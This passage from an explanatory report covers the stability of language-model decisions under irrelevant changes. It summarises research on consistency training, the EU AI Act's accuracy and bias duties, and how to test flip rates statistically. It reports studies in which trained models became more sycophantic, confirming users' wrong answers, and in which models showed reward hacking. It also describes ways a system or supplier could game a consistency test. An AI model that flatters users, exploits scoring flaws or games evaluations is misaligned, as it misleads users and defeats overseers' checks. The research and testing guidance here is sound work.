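The score is 0 if nothing changes, 1 if the effect shrinks to a third, and 2 if it reverses direction. Average scores ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. These are high, but most of the instability may not affect the answer. In the cases examined closely, 60–80% of the important effects were unstable even when the answer stayed the same. Models with lower scores tended to give more consistent answers, so the measure is more useful for comparing models than for predicting when an answer will change.

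Four factors went with lower sensitivity:

- **Instruction training:** almost all models trained to follow instructions or hold conversations were less sensitive than the base models they came from.
- **Size:** within a model family, larger models were less sensitive.
- **Design:** dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, were less sensitive than mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of them. This held even when the number of parameters in use was similar.
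- **Examples in the prompt:** for most models, the largest drop came from adding a single worked example.

Qin and colleagues attribute the first result to supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example responses. But developers often train these models on human preferences too, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. The last factor is the most useful to API customers, who can add an example without retraining the model.

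*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers disagree about whether sycophancy comes from instruction training. One study found that small base models, which have not had this training, abandoned their answers about half the time when challenged, while another found that base models hardly ever gave in. Researchers disagree partly because they measure sycophancy in different ways.

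### When the clean answer is wrong

Consistency training trains a model to repeat its clean answer, whether or not that answer is right. In Gupta and colleagues' training data, the cue named the correct option for 239 of 1,213 questions. Gemma's clean answer was wrong on 144 of those 239, so output matching trained it to reject a correct suggestion and keep its mistake. The same happened with Llama on 114 questions.

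One response is to filter the data. For their framing tests, Irpan and colleagues kept only requests that the model refused when asked directly but answered in the misleading version. Filtering requires a person or another model to judge the clean answers, so the method loses part of its main advantage.

Correcting the targets did not solve the problem either. Gupta and colleagues tried a version of output matching that kept correct targets, replaced a wrong target with the right answer if the cue suggested that answer, and dropped the remaining questions. The model stayed more responsive to correct suggestions but was less resistant to wrong ones.

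### When useful information stops mattering

Training a model to ignore irrelevant changes can also make it ignore details that should affect the answer. Gupta and colleagues took questions that their models answered wrongly without help and added either a correct suggestion or a wrong one. Before training, each kind of suggestion swayed more than half of the answers. After training, each swayed far fewer, and for every method the drop for correct suggestions was within 7 percentage points of the drop for wrong ones.

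Accepting only correct suggestions is a demanding test, because "I believe the answer is B" doesn't show whether B is right. A model can pass if it can check each suggestion against what it knows. A user who corrects a model's mistake would still want it to reconsider, but none of the four methods taught either model to do so selectively.

Chua and colleagues found a related side effect. Their trained model scored about as well as the original on a general test of following instructions, but its accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0% on tasks that required it to repeat a user's mistakes. Ignoring a mistake is wrong if, for instance, the user has asked for an exact quotation.

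A possible remedy is to reward correct answers whether the suggestion is right or wrong. Gupta and colleagues describe another group's experiment in which the suggestion was right half the time, and the models continued to perform well when it was right. This remedy requires correct answers for training, a requirement that consistency training was supposed to avoid.

The position of the cue mattered too. The main training runs always put it before the question. When it came at the very end of the prompt, the two methods that match internal computations removed less than a tenth of the harmful effect. Training with the cue in four different positions made output matching work better for cues at the end, but on Llama it halved the improvement for cues at the start.

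### Can consistency training make sycophancy worse?

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, applied seven methods to 108 models that they had trained to misbehave. To make models sycophantic, they trained them on arithmetic problems in which the user's answer was always right and the model confirmed it. They then tested whether the models would also confirm wrong answers.

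Activation matching increased sycophancy by 18.8 percentage points on average and reduced it in only 2 of 20 runs. Output matching increased it by 10.0 points but reduced it in 7 of 20 runs, so the increase could be due to chance. Both methods cut reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how people score its work, by 55.2 and 48.5 points respectively. Africa and Mani suggest that sycophancy is harder to remove because it is a stable habit, while reward hacking takes many different forms.

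Africa and Mani's results seem to contradict those of Irpan and colleagues. Africa and Mani say that the earlier study used ordinary models, whose clean answers were mostly sound, while their own models were already sycophantic and often produced the unwanted behaviour even on clean prompts. This explanation is incomplete, because the clean prompt in their sample pair only asks for a calculation and contains no opinion to agree with.

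A comparison of starting models provides stronger evidence that the starting point matters. Consistency training increased sycophancy by 19.8 points in versions made from Llama base models, but had almost no net effect in versions made from instruction-trained models. The finding should therefore concern developers who apply consistency training early more than those who apply it to a finished chat model.

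Further training on a model's own answers does not by itself seem to increase sycophancy. Sycophancy fell by 0.7 points when Africa and Mani trained models on one greedy answer per prompt, but rose by 7.8 points when they had the models revise their drafts and trained them on the revisions.

Africa and Mani advise developers to reduce sycophancy before consistency training and to test for it again afterwards. Gupta and colleagues add that these tests should include correct suggestions and cues in new positions.

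## Showing that a system meets legal and procurement requirements

An operator who has reduced a system's flips may also have to prove it to a regulator or a buyer. None of the main European and US rules sets a maximum flip rate or a maximum gap between groups. The EU's AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of performance from some systems, so the company behind such a system must choose a number and defend it with evidence.

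### Whom the AI Act binds

The Act's articles on accuracy and unfair bias apply only to high-risk systems. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) gives credit assessment, recruitment, education and critical infrastructure as examples. The Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, also includes deciding who qualifies for essential public benefits. Annex III probably doesn't cover a shop's refund assistant.

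The EU AI Act places most duties on the provider. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, defines a provider as anyone who develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. Putting a system into service includes using it oneself, so a benefits office that builds its own assistant on a commercial model is a provider, while an office that buys a finished product is a deployer. The Act also binds companies outside the EU if people use the system's output in the EU.

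### Article 15: accuracy, robustness and consistent performance

*Article 15*, as published by the Future of Life Institute, requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform "consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". The phrase "in those respects" means that the level of accuracy must hold up over time, not that the system must give the same answer each time. A system that scores 70% every month is therefore consistent in accuracy even if its flip rate is 42%.

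Paragraph 4 gives a better legal reason to care about flips, because it requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults or inconsistencies, particularly those that arise from interaction with people. A refusal that turns into an approval because the applicant misspelt a word seems to fit that description, although the Act does not define "inconsistencies". *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) supports a broad reading, concluding that robustness and cybersecurity both require resilience against disruptions to performance.

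The provider must declare the system's accuracy, and how it was measured, in the instructions for use. An average accuracy figure alone could hide many flips. Article 13 also requires the instructions to cover robustness and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups of people. On measurement, Article 15 only tells the Commission to "encourage" benchmarks and measurement methods.

### Article 10: bias in the data

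Article 10 concerns a system's data more than its answers. According to the European Commission's *Article 10*, providers must examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to illegal discrimination. They must take "appropriate measures" to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. The data must also be "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose. The Commission's summary calls for data "free of errors", but the binding text requires this only "to the best extent possible".

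A benefits office that builds on a commercial model usually cannot inspect the model's training data. Article 10 covers only the test data if a provider develops a system without training a model. It is unclear whether this exception applies to an office that uses a model someone else trained, but the office's test cases must meet the article's criteria either way. Counterfactual pairs are an obvious way to detect the biases the article describes, though it does not mention them.

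Comparing real outcomes across ethnic groups requires sensitive personal data. In the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the new Article 4a allows providers to process such data for this purpose, but only if other data, including synthetic data, is inadequate. Providers should therefore test pairs with invented names first. They may not give other parties access to the sensitive data, which will make outside audits harder. They must also delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first, so a later retest may need new data. Deployers, and providers of systems that are not high-risk, may use the same exception, but Article 4a does not require them to look for bias.

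### The new dates

The rules for the uses in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect six days earlier and moved the date to 2 December 2027. For high-risk systems in products already covered by EU safety law, the date is now 2 August 2028. According to the preamble of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), the late preparation of technical standards partly caused the extra burden on companies.

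The Commission had proposed to make the start date depend on when standards became available, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead, so the duties will begin even if the standards are unfinished.

A system on the market before the relevant date is exempt from the rules unless its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says older systems lose the exemption if they are "substantially modified", but the regulation refers to "significant changes in their designs" and defines "substantial modification" separately. Replacing the underlying language model could well count as a significant change, so an old system may not stay exempt.

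Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* reports that the duties to monitor systems in use and report serious incidents have applied to some product-related systems since 2 August 2026. But the article that defines which systems are high-risk is among those postponed, so it is also unclear which products these duties could cover yet. The Commission's guidance on monitoring plans is not due until September 2027.

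### The missing standards

A harmonised standard turns the Act's general duties into technical specifications. Companies do not have to use one. However, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, if a system follows a standard that the EU has cited in its Official Journal, authorities must presume that it meets the corresponding requirements and bear the burden of proving otherwise.

The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas, including accuracy and robustness. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, shows that CEN and CENELEC had published a standard on quality management by July 2026. Those on bias, data quality and risk management were still in development. Danish Standards expected the bias and data drafts to go out for public consultation in September.

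The standard on accuracy seems to be further behind. ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025), from Serbia's standards body, lists a draft Part 2 that covered accuracy and robustness together. In Luxembourg's later list, Part 2 is about transparency, and the major projects include no general standard on accuracy or robustness. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* now lists accuracy as Part 4, and DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives 4 August 2026 as the German project's start date, 16 months before the first deadline. The title of Part 4 no longer includes robustness, the property most relevant to flips.

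To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that an AI standard can skip its final vote if the consultation result is positive. Comments from the consultation can then be addressed only in the next version, so a first edition may contain faults that reviewers already pointed out. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) added pressure for more openness about how these bodies work.

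International standards already cover some of this, including a series on the robustness of neural networks. They can help a provider design a test, but following them does not give the provider a legal presumption of conformity unless the EU adopts and cites them.

### US definitions and purchasing rules

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary risk framework for AI that takes its definitions of validation and reliability from international standards. Validation means confirming, with objective evidence, that a system meets the requirements for a specific intended use. Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. Both definitions are useful only after someone has written down what the system must do.

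In early 2026 NIST published draft practices for automated benchmark tests and a report on statistical methods. The report distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider range of questions that set represents, which is usually what a buyer cares about.

In the US, by contrast, an executive order of July 2025 told federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. In December 2025 the White House budget office issued a memo on how to write these principles into contracts. The memo relies heavily on documents, such as a usage policy and a description of the model, and also includes a way for users to report bad answers. A model whose answers lean left or right at random could satisfy the neutrality principle and still be too inconsistent for the agency to use.

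| Text | Whom it binds | Maximum flip rate or group gap |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 10 and 15 | Providers of high-risk systems, from the new dates | None |
| European harmonised standards | Nobody directly | No general accuracy standard yet |
| NIST framework and guidance | Nobody directly | None |
| US order and memo | Federal agencies, and suppliers through their contracts | None |

### What a test with no flips can prove

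Since the rules give no number, a provider has to choose a limit and then run enough cases to support it. If the true flip rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no flips in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If a test finds no flips in 300 cases, the 95% upper bound on the flip rate is about 1%. With only 30 cases, the bound is about 10%, so a small demonstration with no flips does not rule out that the system changes its decision for almost one applicant in ten.

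| Flip rate to rule out | Cases needed if none flips | Cases needed if one flips |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The tester has to choose a row and column before starting. If a tester plans 299 cases but extends the test to 473 after seeing one flip, a system with a true flip rate of 1% has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

A test that allows no flips also rejects many good systems. A system with a true flip rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of passing 300 cases without a flip. In a test of 1,000 cases that allows four flips, its chance of passing rises to about 44%, while a system at the 1% limit passes about 3% of the time. Suppliers of good systems should therefore prefer larger tests.

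### Why the bound covers only similar cases

The calculation assumes that the tester drew the cases at random from those the system will handle. Suppose 95% of benefit applications are clear and flip 0.2% of the time, while the other 5% are borderline and flip 20% of the time. The overall flip rate is about 1.2%. A supplier who tests 300 clear cases has a 55% chance of seeing no flips and could then advertise a rate below 1%. That would be true for clear cases, but one in five borderline applicants would still get a decision that depends on the wording.

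The bound also stops applying when the work changes. A sample of last year's applications in English is weak evidence about applications in Polish or for a benefit that the government introduced this year.

Testing many paraphrases of the same few cases adds little information. If results for paraphrases of the same case have a correlation of 0.8, ten paraphrases of each of 30 cases provide about as much information as 37 independent cases, so the upper bound on the flip rate is about 8%. The bound is also high for small groups. If 15 of the 300 applicants are disabled and none of their decisions flips, the upper bound for disabled applicants is 18%.

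### The evidence file

Article 11 requires a provider to have technical documentation that demonstrates compliance, including the monitoring plan. For a benefits assistant that recommends a decision to an officer, the evidence on consistency could look like this.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Recommends approval, refusal or referral for housing benefit claims written in English |
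| Changes that should not matter | Spelling, order of facts, equivalent wording, the applicant's name |
| Metric | Share of claims whose recommendation differs between the original and one altered version, reported with accuracy and the share of referrals |
| Threshold | Below 0.5% for decisions, with a separate rule for urgent claims |
| Results by group | Net gap for each pair of groups, with its margin of error |
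| Fallback | An officer decides without a recommendation |
| Retesting | A full test before any change of model, prompt or benefit rules |

The Act's definition of intended use includes what the provider claims in its sales material. If the provider advertises the assistant "for all benefits", testing it only on housing claims is not enough.

The threshold should depend on how much harm changed decisions would cause. If the office handles 20,000 claims a year and its appeals team can find and correct 100 wrongly changed decisions, the limit is 100/20,000, or 0.5%. Ruling out a higher rate with 95% confidence takes 598 test cases without a flip. This limit works only if the appeals team finds those 100 decisions, and it may not, because someone who was wrongly refused may never appeal.

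Urgent claims need a stricter limit. If 1,000 of the 20,000 applicants are about to lose their homes, and the office will accept at most one case a year in which a change of wording makes the assistant miss the danger, it must rule out a rate above 0.1%. That would take 2,995 urgent cases, or three years' worth, so the office cannot realistically prove this by testing. It would do better to ask about eviction on the application form and have ordinary code send every applicant who answers "yes" to an officer. Article 15 allows such backup arrangements as a way to achieve robustness.

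For results by group, the file should give the range of true gaps compatible with the measured gap, rather than only reporting that the gap was "not significant". A small test will find no significant gap in almost any system. With 500 pairs and a flip rate of 12%, for example, a measured gap of zero is compatible with a true gap of about 3 points in either direction.

The provider should also keep the raw answers, along with the model version and settings that produced them. When one company makes both the model and the system, the regulator will often be the EU's AI Office. It can demand access to the system and order the company to keep its records.

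### Fixed or context-specific thresholds

With a single legal limit, such as 1%, buyers could compare products, regulators could enforce the rule without arguing about what is "appropriate", and a small town council would not need its own statistician. Without a common limit, one lender could choose 0.5% and another 5% for the same kind of loan, and both could call their choice appropriate.

The same flip rate can do more harm in some uses than in others. A rate of 1% is tolerable when software suggests which leaflet to send, but alarming when it decides who sees a doctor first. The rate also depends on the cases tested. The same system could pass a 1% limit on clear applications and fail it badly on borderline ones, so a legal limit would achieve little unless the law also specified how to choose the cases. A limit can also leave a supplier with little reason to improve a system that already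 passes.

A fixed limit is easiest to justify where many companies do the same task and a regulator can hold a shared set of test cases, as might be possible for consumer credit. Elsewhere, it makes more sense to fix the procedure. The provider would state the limit and the reason for it before the test, draw the cases by an agreed method, and publish the result even if the system fails. The provider would still choose the limit and has an interest in a lenient one, so a buyer or regulator should be able to reject its reason.

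### Tuning to the test

A supplier who knows the test cases can train the model on them or store the answers. Even if the supplier trains honestly against a known list of changes, the improvement may not carry over to other changes. For example, models trained to ignore a cue before the question still followed one at the end of the prompt. The Act defines testing data as data for an "independent evaluation" of the system, and cases that the supplier has already used to improve it hardly qualify. The buyer should write some new cases and keep them secret until the test. Once the supplier has seen the result for each case, those cases are no longer suitable for a final test.

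A supplier can also pass by testing repeatedly. A system with a flip rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 cases without a flip. If the supplier tries ten slightly different versions, each with the same flip rate, and submits the best result, the chance rises to about 40%. The file should therefore list every attempt.

An assistant could also avoid flips by referring every claim to an officer, so the metric in the table includes accuracy and the share of referrals.

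### Unreliable graders

If an LLM judge decides whether two answers match, its mistakes can change the test result. If the judge wrongly reports a flip in 1% of matching pairs, a perfectly consistent system has a 95% chance of failing a 300-case test that allows no flips. A judge that misses flips can make a system look more consistent than it is. If the judge catches 80% of flips and reports none in 300 cases, the upper bound on the system's flip rate is about 1.25% instead of 1%.

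People should check every flip the judge reports, which takes little time because there should be few. They should also check a random sample of the pairs it passed, without seeing its verdicts. Where the output is a fixed label, such as "approve" or "refuse", ordinary code can compare the answers, so the test needs no judge.

### Suppliers who change the model

Test results apply only to the model version tested. If the supplier replaces the model, 300 cases without a flip on the old version do not bound the new version's flip rate. Daily test questions can reveal an unannounced change, but by then the system may already have decided real cases with an untested model.

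A contract can prevent much of this. The buyer can ask for a dated model version, notice before any change, and a period in which both versions remain available so that it can test the new one before switching. Under the amended Article 25, a provider of a high-risk system and the company that supplies its model must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The article does not mention notice of updates, but a provider can hardly show consistent performance throughout a system's lifecycle without such notice. A small provider may struggle to get these terms from a large AI company, although the 2026 amendment strengthens its position by introducing fines for breaches of the Article 25 duty.

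A "substantial modification" is either a change that affects compliance and that the provider did not foresee in its first assessment, or a change to the system's intended purpose. A provider could therefore describe future model updates in that assessment and commit to using a new version only if it passes the same test on new cases. Updates within that plan should be easier to defend than unforeseen ones.
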